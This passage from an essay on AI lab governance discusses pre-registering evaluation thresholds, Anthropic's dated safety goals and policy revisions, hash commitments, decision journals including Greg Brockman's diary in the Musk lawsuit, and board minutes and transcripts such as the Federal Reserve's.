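The team must also disclose what it already knows. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for reporting how many versions of a prompt the researchers tried, which models they used during development, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Disclosure matters even more in a lab, where staff test unfinished copies of a model for months. If the team had already seen an earlier copy solve 8 tasks, it might have chosen a threshold of 10 because that was just above the score it expected. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed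 format for reporting AI tests, adds two items to register after building the test and before running it: how the team expects the score to compare with a baseline, and checks that the tasks and scoring code work.

A lab could prevent most tuning by registering its plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an experiment that did this. The researchers tried their method on 14 existing models, then on March 25, 2026 committed to the data, model settings, exclusion rules and thresholds. They later ran the plan on six models released after that date, so they could not have fitted it to those models' results. The main test was the first of the six, Grok 4.20.

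In the invented example, the model solves 9 of the 40 tasks on March 9. Under the rule, the lab can release it with ordinary safeguards. The table compares that case with two others in which somebody changed the test after seeing the results.

| What the lab did | Solved under the registered rule | Solved as reported | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the plan | 9 | 9 | Ordinary safeguards, as the rule requires |
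| Gave the model a second attempt at each failed task | 9 | 12 | Stronger safeguards, which the rule did not require |
| Counted a task as solved only if the model also explained its method | 11 | 9 | Ordinary safeguards, although the rule required stronger ones |

The final report would show 9 solved tasks whether the lab followed its plan or tightened the scoring to get below 10. A reader who also has the registration can ask the lab why solving a task now requires an explanation as well as the secret string.

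The retry is a harder case, because it may well be the better test. Real attackers don't stop after one failure. But a retry can only raise the count, and one more solved task is enough to reach the threshold of ten. If the model has a 5% chance on a second attempt at each of the 31 tasks it failed, the probability that it solves at least one more is 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80%. Solving ten tasks is therefore much easier with two attempts than with one. The team should report both counts, date the change and say who proposed it, and register two attempts with a suitable threshold for the next model.

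A result of 9 is also too close to 10 to be strong evidence either way. If the 40 tasks are a fair sample of what attackers do, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from about 12% to 38%, or 5 to 15 tasks out of 40. A better rule would have set a grey zone in advance, such as 7 to 12 solved tasks, in which the lab must run another set of tasks before deciding. The lab could still add the stronger safeguards, and would then record that it had departed from its rule by being more cautious, and why.

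*IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models leave out medical information that people need, includes a real table of this kind, which lists each registered test beside the one the researchers ran. For the first hypothesis, they had planned to exclude empty answers. In the analysis, they kept GPT-5.2's empty answers and scored each as a 4, on a scale where the hypothesis needed a median above 0.5. They disclosed the change and reported that under the original rule, five of the six models met the test and GPT-5.2 did not. There may be a good case for treating an empty answer as harmful, and the table lets readers consider it knowing that GPT-5.2's result depends on it.

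### Anthropic's dated goals

The dated goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) come close to pre-registration for the company's safety work, though not for its releases. When Anthropic completes or meaningfully changes a goal, it moves the old wording to an archive page, *Previous goals* (2026), with the date of each version and an explanation. For several goals, it also stated how confident it was that it would succeed. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic describes the goals as targets against which it will openly grade itself, "not hard commitments."

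One of these goals concerned red-teaming, or attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards through a bug bounty. On February 19, 2026, it set the goal of building an internal method at least as good as all the bounty hunters together at defeating its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. The goal focused on chemical and biological weapons, and the company had "moderate confidence" of meeting it by the deadline of January 1, 2027. It also said in advance that the test would be a report on whether the internal findings, taken together, were more substantial than those from the bounty.

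Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early. It had compared an automated system with bounties run between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

That is a strong result, and readers can check it against the archived wording of the goal. The goal mentioned both chemical and biological weapons, but the test covered only biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with the best single submission for each combination, which may not be the same as the hunters' collective ability. It had not fixed the questions, the number of comparisons or the margin in February, and it judged the outcome itself. A full pre-registration would have settled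 these points before the test, though none of them suggests that the company failed.

The second goal, which had a more complicated outcome, concerned Claude's Constitution, the public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. On February 19 the company set itself a deadline of October 1 to keep the document current, check samples of its training data against it, and assess its models' behaviour with thoroughly tested methods. It had high confidence in some parts of the goal and moderate confidence in others.

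Anthropic had originally promised to update the public document within 90 days of relevant internal updates. On July 10 it changed the wording so that the 90 days began when it deployed a model trained on the updated text. Anthropic called this a clarification. It probably also gave the company more time, since training and deploying a model come after rewriting the document. The archive keeps both versions, so readers can compare them.

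Anthropic retired the goal on October 19, eighteen days after the deadline. It reported that it had kept the Constitution up to date and made its behaviour assessments routine, but had tested its arguments less extensively than intended. It had also tried the check on training data, but stopped running it routinely because it had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. This account is unusually frank for a company, but Anthropic labelled the goal "retired" and did not grade each part as met or missed.

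Anthropic also postponed the first phase of a security project on May 5, moving the deadline from May 15 to September 30. It explained that it had moved the resources to a broader security goal that it thought would do more for safety. Outsiders can disagree with that choice, but they can see that Anthropic announced it before the original deadline.

The roadmap's dates, old versions and reasons for changes are its most useful features as a model for decision records. Its forecasts are less useful, because nobody can score "moderate confidence" without knowing what probability it stands for. The goals also describe planned work, and missing one has no fixed consequence for whether the company releases a model. Anthropic's policy does require the next Risk Report to discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals, which gives Anthropic another chance to say what happened to the Constitution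 goal.

### When the evidence outruns the rule

Critics object that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and Anthropic's history gives them good evidence. The company based its first policy, in 2023, on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would apply a defined set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of the 2026 rewrite, says the company defined the early levels in detail but left the later ones open because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

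In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and began requiring staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a capability threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That approval had been the company's closest equivalent to a registered report. The February 2026 rewrite extended the change to safeguards, and Anthropic said it had found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

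A set of tasks that separated dangerous models from harmless ones in January may be far too easy by June, and a lab that kept its old threshold would then learn very little from it.

Anthropic also justified the 2026 rewrite by arguing that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It said it could therefore no longer promise to meet its strictest standards regardless of what rivals did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considered the main change to be that Anthropic had stopped promising not to release potentially unsafe models if somebody else did so first. Holden Karnofsky defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but granted that people could easily have got the impression that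 it was binding itself. Competitors' behaviour has no bearing on whether a test is out of date, and readers can separate the two arguments only because Anthropic published both.

A lab may change its pre-registered rules as long as it dates and explains each change. Binney and colleagues call a pre-registration "a plan not a prison". *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of how researchers compare prediction models, logged 147 amendments, each with a record of how the researchers had verified it. Because few readers will work through 147 entries, the researchers also disclosed, where it was relevant, any amendment that affected a hypothesis. A lab could do the same for changes to scoring or thresholds.

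The explanation has to include which results the people who made the change had already seen. If a lab plans to test a model in April, raising a threshold in February is routine, but raising it in April, the day after the model scored 11, is the kind of change pre-registration is meant to expose.

Anthropic's changelog does not settle this question in at least one important case. The company revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research in April 2026 and again in July. In July it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic dated the change and explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. It attributed the revision to issues that had "come up in discussion". It did not state how close its models were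 to the threshold at the time, so readers can't tell whether a measurement prompted the company to rule out a broader reading.

A lab that relies on arguments instead of fixed tests can still pre-register which findings would defeat its case for safety. Otherwise, staff can keep the case from ever failing by adapting it to whatever they find.

### Registering in private

A lab will rarely want to publish its hacking tasks and thresholds before a release, since attackers and competitors would read them too. It can still prove later what it wrote, with a hash commitment. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, and nobody has a practical way to work back from the code to the file or to write a second file that matches it. The lab would proceed as follows:

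1. Save the registration as a single file and stop editing it. One extra space would produce a completely different code.
2. Generate a long random string, called a salt, and add it to the file.
3. Run the file through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a code of 64 characters.
4. Send the code to an independent timestamping service, which returns a signed statement of when it received it. The lab can also publish the code.
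5. Deposit the file, including the salt, with a third party.
6. On a date fixed in advance, release the file. Anyone can run it through the same function and check that the code matches.

The salt protects against guessing. Suppose the lab uses a standard form, and a competitor can guess every word of it except the threshold. Without a salt, the competitor could compute the code for each threshold from 1 to 40 and see which one the lab had published. With a salt of 32 random bytes, the competitor would also have to guess the salt, which has far too many possible values to try.

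The deposit is necessary because the published code can't restore a missing file. If the plan later looked embarrassing, the lab could claim to have lost it, and the code would prove only that some file had once existed. The depositary could be a university archive, a law firm or an auditor. Researchers often use online repositories. Binney and colleagues report that the Open Science Framework keeps a registration private for at most four years, while AsPredicted lets it stay private indefinitely. A fixed limit is better for later study because the lab can't put off disclosure forever. For sensitive material, the lab could register only the code on such a site and leave the file with a depositary with suitable security.

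These steps prove that a particular text existed by a particular time and has not been altered since, but not that the lab registered only one version. In the invented example, the lab could commit to three files with thresholds of 5, 10 and 15, wait for the score of 9, and reveal whichever file suited it. To prevent this, the lab should list one registration for each decision in a public, numbered log and promise in advance that no other file counts. The depositary should also report how many files it has received and open all of them on the agreed date.

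A timestamp also doesn't prove that the lab wrote the plan before it saw the results. The team could have run all 40 tasks in the morning and registered its threshold in the afternoon. If the lab has kept its machine logs, an auditor could check this by comparing the timestamp with the logs of every earlier run of the tasks, including runs on unfinished versions of the model.

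## Decision journals: what each person thought at the time

A registered rule is a group document, and people may sign it for different reasons. A decision journal is one person's dated note of what they expect, how sure they are and why, written when they decide. It can record what official papers leave out, such as a doubt the writer kept from colleagues, pressure from a launch date, exhaustion, or an option the writer dropped before the meeting.

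In November 2017 Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, was using his private journal to work out what to do about a dispute with Elon Musk over the organisation's structure. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he ended up ranking three options, from best to worst: a for-profit company with a suitable control structure, a well-funded nonprofit, and quitting with his co-founder Ilya Sutskever to do their own thing. An official paper would probably not have mentioned the third option. The list is public only because the journal became evidence in a lawsuit.

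### Where the practice comes from

Executives and investors kept decision journals before anyone sold templates for them. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Andy Grove, later Intel's chief executive, wrote in composition notebooks from the month the company started in 1968, to sharpen his thinking. The investor George Soros kept a diary of his fund's positions and his reasons for them from August 1985 to November 1986, and then published it. The management writer Peter Drucker told managers to write down what they expected from each key decision and compare it with the results nine to twelve months later.

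Researchers who study bias in decisions came to similar advice. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended writing down what you expect to happen and why, because people later remember their reasoning as better than it was. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping A Decision Journal* quotes him and has a template with space for the alternatives, the expected outcome as a percentage, and how the writer was feeling. Farnam Street, an advice website, has its own template and compares a journal to quality control in a factory.

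The Alliance designed its template for individuals making their own decisions. The writer records the decision first, then how sure they are that it will work. Someone who has just committed to a plan has a motive to sound sure of it, and in a lab they will also have heard what their colleagues think. A lab's form should therefore put the confidence estimate first.

### A one-page form

Each decider fills in the first five items alone, before any discussion, and the last within a day of the meeting.

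1. **Estimate.** The probability of each event on a short list, with a date by which it will or won't have happened. All the deciders get the same list with the same wording.
2. **Reasons.** The two or three that matter most, and which test results the writer has actually read.
3. **What would change the writer's mind.** Something observable, such as a test score or a confirmed incident.
4. **Options already dropped.** Each with a line on why.
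5. **Circumstances.** Pressure, mood, lack of sleep, or a personal stake in the outcome.
6. **After the meeting.** A new estimate, what moved it, and anything the writer decided not to say.

An experiment supports the instruction to work alone. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers. Those students' estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate. A researcher who collects estimates only after a meeting may mistake such convergence for independent agreement.

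Putting the number before the reasons is a judgment call, meant to keep people from arguing their case first and then picking a number to match. The writer should never edit the first five items later, and can make a hash commitment to the text before the meeting starts so that any change can be detected.

### Three estimates behind one word

Suppose a lab is about to release a model that can operate a customer's computer. Each of the three people making the decision privately fills in a form with their estimate of the chance of a serious misuse incident within 90 days, defined as a confirmed crime committed with the model that caused more than $1 million in damage. After the meeting, the lab officially records that they reviewed the risk of misuse and judged it acceptable. Their private forms contain the following.

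| | Head of product | Head of security | Head of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the meeting | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Main reason | No such incident with the last model | Criminals have cheaper tools | Filters missed 6 of 20 harmful requests in languages other than English |
| What would change their mind | One confirmed case in the first two weeks | Criminals advertising access to the model | Filters that miss no more than 1 in 20 |
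| After the meeting | 5% | 10% | 20%, because security can close an account within an hour. Did not mention the language test, since partners already had the launch date |

All three people agreed to release the model, but the word "acceptable" covered estimates of the danger that differed by a factor of six. Recording only the average, 15%, would hide this disagreement almost as much as the official record does.

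The reasons help explain the gap. Only the head of safeguards mentions the language test, so the other two may never have seen the result. A researcher could check the machine logs to see whether they had opened it. If they had read it and still said 5% and 10%, the spread would reflect a real difference of judgment. The last row shows that the head of safeguards had a good reason for lowering the estimate but a bad reason for keeping quiet about the test. To anyone else in the room, both would have looked like agreement.

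A researcher would also want to know why someone who estimated a 30% chance of serious misuse was still willing to release. Perhaps they expected the benefits to outweigh the risk, or thought refusing would be futile. The form gives only part of the answer, but an interviewer can use it to decide what to ask.

The forms would matter most if something went wrong. After an incident in the second month, all three people might remember having been worried, but only one of them would have recorded it on the form. One outcome still can't settle whose estimate was best. An incident is six times as likely if the true chance is 30% as if it is 5%. But 90 days without an incident are only about 1.4 times as likely at 5% as at 30% (95% against 70%), so a release that goes well is weak evidence against the person who worried. Over twenty comparable releases, the 5% estimate would imply about one incident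 and the 30% estimate about six, so a researcher could begin to score the forecasters.

Some of the spread may also be noise. One person may give high numbers for everything, or may write 30% to avoid blame later. A researcher can spot these habits only by comparing several forms from the same person.

### What researchers have tested

No published trial seems to have compared people who keep a decision journal with people who don't. The case for journals is based on experiments that tested individual parts of the practice and on a good deal of advice.

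The best evidence for decision journals is about memory. The memory errors that Fischhoff and Beyth found after Nixon's trips are reason enough to keep written estimates for later study. There is less evidence that keeping them also makes the writer better at making decisions.

Forecasting tournaments come closest to testing that claim. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored a contest in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on world events, updated them as news came in, and saw how accurate they had been. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took less than an hour. Across the four years, the trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than the untrained. Forecasters in teams also did better than those working alone, which is a reason to write private estimates before a discussion rather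 than instead of one.

The forecasting tournaments show that people can estimate useful probabilities for complicated questions and get better at it. But everyone in them recorded their forecasts, including the untrained volunteers, so the results can't show the effect of recording. The forecasters also worked on many questions that had clear answers and got regular feedback, which gave them far more to learn from than an executive who makes four big release decisions a year.

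In *Decision Advisor*, Sadurska, Greenberg and Castle (2024) ran a randomized trial of a structured digital program that guides people through a difficult personal choice. The program is closer to the form than to a diary. Travis M. and Greenberg later relaunched it without the parts that the trial suggested were unhelpful. Some fields in a lab's own form will probably be unhelpful too, and the lab could find out which by giving different versions to different teams.

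Training can also change decisions outside the laboratory. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* describes an experiment in which 290 graduate students solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, some before and some after a single training session. Those trained beforehand were 19% less likely to choose the inferior answer, which confirmed their initial hypothesis. This result is encouraging for training, but the students did not keep journals. The question about mood and the habit of reviewing old entries every few months, which the Alliance for Decision Education also recommends, are still supported only by advice.

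### Why people stop writing

Software engineers have tried keeping similar records. From the 1970s, researchers built systems for recording design rationale, the reasons behind a design and the alternatives its designers rejected. One early method, by Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel, had people list each issue, the possible positions on it and the arguments for and against. Around 1990, a team at the computer company NCR used a plain-text version of the method on a real project and reported that reviewing the notes exposed gaps in the design early enough to save money. However, few teams made a habit of recording design rationale.

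Jonathan Grudin, who studied software for groups, identified the most likely reason in 1988. Such systems tend to fail when one person does the extra work and someone else benefits. An automatic meeting scheduler, for example, saves time for the manager who calls the meeting, but only if everyone else keeps an electronic calendar up to date. Recording design rationale has the same problem with a longer delay, because the engineer writes today for a colleague who may need the explanation in three years, or never. This can happen even when engineers know the explanation is valuable. When Antony Tang and colleagues surveyed practitioners in 2006, the 81 who gave usable answers said that documenting reasons was important, but also described barriers to doing it.

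This problem is even worse for a decision journal kept for later study, because an executive might fill in the form the night before a launch mainly for the benefit of a historian in 2040. The lab could give the writer something back sooner by returning each form, with the outcomes filled in, on the day its forecasts fall due. It could also reduce the work by keeping the form to a page and asking for one only when a decision meets the lab's rule for opening a record. Nobody has shown that these measures would keep busy people writing for years.

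### Brockman's journal

Brockman has kept a journal without needing an incentive since 2010, when he was choosing what to study in college. He typed it on a laptop, and he kept it because writing helped him think. Cohen reports that when Brockman was asked in court what audience he had written for, he answered "Myself". He also testified that he used the journal when working through decisions or when very important things happened.

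In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit, and its founders had come to believe that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. They discussed adding a for-profit company but disagreed over how much of it Elon Musk, one of the largest donors, would control. On September 20 Musk wrote that the others could either continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit or do something on their own, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Sam Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Greg Brockman sent word through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, that he would like to continue with it.

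His private notes were less settled. In one entry from that period, he called the moment the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge's order dates this entry to September, but the Local News Matters trial report dates the line about money to August. On November 6, after breakfast with Sutskever, he wrote that they "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public mission. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Later in the entry, he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]" and that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

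Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had paid for. His lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of the journal through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. The public learned of the journal in January 2026. That month Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted it at length in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026), which sent the case to trial. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive Musk. She did not find that he had intended to, because the law required her at that stage to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk.

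The two sides disagreed most over the word "committed". Musk's lawyers took it to mean the general assurances Musk had already received, and read the entry as Brockman admitting that those assurances were false. OpenAI says the word referred to a specific offer from October, when Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" by giving him two more board seats, promising not to leave for some time and agreeing not to recruit his staff. They never accepted, and on this reading Brockman was explaining why accepting would be dishonest. Brockman had no reason to define the word, since he knew what he meant.

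The text around the quotation gives OpenAI some support. Right after the line about a lie, Brockman drafted something they could truthfully tell Musk, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. Musk's filing left that out. But in the same entry Brockman also wrote "the true answer is that we want him out", and predicted that if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest about still wanting one without him. OpenAI answers that their preference was not secret and that they had shared it with Musk and his staff. The journal is mainly evidence of what Brockman thought, so to settle that point a historian would have to compare it with what he and the others told Musk.

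The line about stealing the nonprofit has a similar problem. Musk's lawyers used it as evidence that Brockman had a guilty conscience. According to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the trial, Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had considered removing Musk from the board, but decided against it because, although it felt right for the mission, it felt wrong personally. If the line was about removing Musk, it records a moral doubt that Brockman then acted on.

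The layout of the November entry adds to the confusion. Brockman mixes notes of a conversation with Altman, the breakfast with Sutskever, remarks by Zilis, an account of what Musk said, and his own reactions, often without marking whose view is whose. When OpenAI published long extracts, it coloured the passages that recorded Musk's words so that readers could tell them apart. OpenAI chose its extracts to support its defence in court, just as Musk's lawyers had chosen theirs to support his case.

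At the trial, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, returned to the question about $1 billion. Brockman said he had meant an outcome that would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. His stake was by then worth close to $30 billion, and Molo asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion. Local News Matters reported that he had not. Brockman also testified that he had never made a commitment to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Xu Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). He called the public reading of his journal "very painful" but said he was not ashamed of anything in it.

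Even a damaging reading of the entries might not have been enough to prove fraud. Law professor Sam Brunson told Roytburg before the trial that it was hard to see how OpenAI had defrauded Musk unless its leaders had explicitly promised him never to create a for-profit subsidiary (*Musk vs. Altman*, 2026).

The court never chose between the readings. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*). Musk said he would appeal.

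Brockman's journal is unusually candid but hard for a researcher to interpret. Within a few weeks he recorded greed, loyalty, fear of a fight and moral discomfort, most of which a tidier document would probably have left out. The one-page form would have reduced the ambiguity, because an entry that gave the chance of converting to a for-profit within a year, and separately noted what he had told Musk, would be much harder to read in two ways. It might also have given Musk's lawyers stronger evidence. A lab could ask for the form and leave any private diary to its author, though a court may be able to demand both.

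Brockman testified that he stopped writing about OpenAI in his journal in 2023, but he did not say why. Musk did not sue until 2024, so the lawsuit is not an obvious explanation. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and Brockman resigned in protest, though both returned within days. If Brockman had stopped writing about OpenAI by then, his journal has no account of one of the company's most disputed decisions.

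## Minutes and transcripts: what the deciding body said

OpenAI's board decided to dismiss Altman, and a board's minutes are the official account of its decisions. Minutes are a summary that the members have approved, not a word-for-word transcript.

At most companies, the company secretary or a lawyer takes notes at the meeting and drafts the minutes from them. The company's lawyers edit the draft, the chair reads it, and the directors approve it at their next meeting. Many companies then destroy the notes and earlier drafts, so only the approved version survives.

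Minutes are usually brief because companies keep them mainly to prove that enough directors attended, considered the matter and voted. Extra detail adds little to that proof and may help someone who later sues. Directors also tend to prefer minutes that present the board as united.

Boards usually approve minutes weeks after the meeting, which creates a further problem for later study. If a board approves a release on June 1 and the minutes on July 15, the directors check the draft after six weeks of news about the model. A director who asks for a change may by then remember the meeting as more cautious or more confident than it was.

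### Four levels of detail

A lab can choose how much its minutes contain. Suppose the head of safeguards in the earlier invented example had mentioned the language test at the release meeting and voted against the launch. The same meeting could produce any of these records.

| Type | What it would contain | What a researcher would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Action minutes | "The committee approved the release." | Why, and whether anyone disagreed |
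| Reasoned minutes | The decision, and the reason that security can close a misused account within an hour | Who doubted that reason |
| Minutes that name dissenters | All of that, and the head of safeguards' vote against, because filters missed 6 of 20 harmful requests in languages other than English | How the argument went, and who changed their mind |
| Full transcript | Every remark, including one that partners already had the launch date | What people said before the meeting, or left unsaid |

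More detail helps researchers as long as people still say what they think. Detailed minutes have shown researchers a good deal about how some boards work, and the US Federal Reserve has provided an unusual test of whether a full transcript changes the discussion.

### What eleven boards' minutes revealed

Few companies let outsiders read their minutes. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) analysed the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. These minutes were unusually detailed, including what each person said and averaging 14 pages for a board meeting.

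Their working paper, *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), uses one year of minutes from each company, between 2007 and 2009, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. The researchers divided the minutes into 1,422 updates and 1,037 decisions, for a total of 2,459 items. For each item, Schwartz-Ziv recorded the topic, whether the directors had more than one option, and whether they asked for more information or took an initiative of their own. For decisions, she also recorded whether the vote was unanimous and whether it followed the chief executive's proposal. She did all the coding herself and reviewed it at least twice. This helps with consistency, but without a second coder there is no way to tell how often another reader would have judged an item differently.

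The boards rejected the chief executive's proposal, wholly or in part, only 2.5% of the time, and only 1% of the time on business matters. They saw a single option in 99% of cases. But in 63% of meetings they asked for more information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once.

The 2.5% figure is based on votes, so it excludes arguments that ended before the vote. At two of the companies, directors thought the proposed annual budget was far too high. One board told its chief executive to prepare a smaller one, which counted as a disagreement. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the budget unchanged. Action minutes would have recorded the second meeting as routine.

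The minutes also helped correct the public story of why some executives left. Four of the eleven companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive that year, and in at least two cases the board had forced out someone who may have seemed to leave by choice. One of these companies announced that its chief executive had accepted another job and thanked him for his contribution, but directors had told him several times that they no longer thought he was the right person. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also interviewed directors briefly about these cases, so even very detailed minutes needed some explanation from people who had been there.

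Directors of state-controlled companies may behave differently from directors of an AI lab, and the minutes could not include conversations outside the boardroom. Still, a researcher who finds that a lab's board almost never opposed its chief executive should check how many options the board was given before concluding that everyone agreed.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

To find out whether recording changes what people say, a researcher needs to compare what they say on the record with what they say when they think nobody will ever read it. This is normally impossible, but the Federal Reserve accidentally made it possible.

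The Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) explains that staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and that members believed the tapes were later erased. Staff did record over the tapes, but they first typed near-verbatim transcripts and kept copies. Most members learned of the copies on a conference call on October 15, 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later applied the same rule to new ones.

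Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the public record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test his prediction because they had transcripts from before and after members learned that their words would be published.

The transcripts showed that votes understate disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Voting members did so 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%, while the rate of dissent in official votes was 7.5%. The first two figures are corrections of the 28% and 34% given in the original article. Meade also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in the justices' private conference and 9% in the published decisions.

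Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared the discussions before and after the members learned of the transcripts. After allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts, they found that members became less likely to speak against Greenspan's proposal. They used votes as a check, because the Fed had published those all along. Learning of the transcripts should therefore not have affected how members voted, and in their model it did not.

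*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) compared the 32 meetings of 1989–1992 with the 32 of 1994–1997. Spoken disagreements by voting members fell from 48 to 27, but dissenting votes fell proportionally further, from 35 to 13, so something other than fear of the transcripts may have made the committee more harmonious. The paper looked for signs that interest-rate decisions had become easier and found none. The Fed changed rates five times in the first period and ten times in the second.

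Their explanation is that the real debate moved to conversations before the meeting. The seven governors work in the same building in Washington, while the twelve regional bank presidents are spread across the country. Spoken disagreements fell from 17 to 5 among voting governors, but only from 31 to 22 among the presidents. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that the governors had a real exchange of ideas with Greenspan at a board meeting the day before, without the regional presidents. But Meyer joined after the change, so he could not say whether these conversations had been less common before it.

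### Better prepared and more cautious

Hansen and colleagues used software to measure how the discussion changed. They counted the words, questions and numbers in each member's remarks. They then used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much of a speech each group accounts for. They analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members reported on the economy, usually from prepared material. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded.

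A comparison of the years before and after 1993 could also reflect changes in the economy or in how the Fed edited its transcripts, so the researchers also compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have less established reputations, so they should react more strongly to the prospect of publication. The last column of the table gives the extra change for a newcomer compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed. All figures are percentages of the average before the 1993 change.

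| Measure | Average change, all members | Extra change for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers mentioned, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Separate statements, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | No clear change | +3.5% |

Newcomers brought more data and raised a wider range of topics in the economic discussion. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and stayed closer to their colleagues' topics. Publication seems to have made them prepare more and take fewer risks in the meeting.

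The evidence that newcomers held back their dissent is weaker than the rest. The 3.5% comes from a model that predicts dissent from the topics a member discusses. In the hand-coded record of who had disagreed, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

Hansen and colleagues weighed the gain from preparation against the loss from conformity by measuring how much other members later took up topics that a newcomer had raised. Newcomers' influence rose after 1993, including on Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that the gain was probably at least as large as the loss. This evidence is indirect, because colleagues can take up a topic without making a better decision.

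In the newest analysis, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) assess the quality of the advice more directly, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They too found that disagreement fell after 1993, by about ten percentage points among governors and less than half that among regional presidents. But they estimate that members were more likely to recommend the right policy once they expected publication, because they suppressed their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. Advice improved in recessions and got worse in booms, with a net gain. This result depends on the researchers' model of which policy was right at each meeting, so it is less certain than the fall in disagreement.

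If a lab starts keeping transcripts, its staff will probably come to meetings better prepared and argue less. This happened at the Fed even with a five-year delay before publication. For most labs, minutes that give the reasons for a decision and name any dissenters are probably a better choice than a transcript, especially if each member has already written a private estimate. Such minutes leave people room to think aloud, but nobody has tested this combination at a lab.

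### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 16, 2023, OpenAI directors Helen Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley signed a document that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as his interim replacement. The board's public explanation was that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". When he returned, most of the directors who had removed him left.

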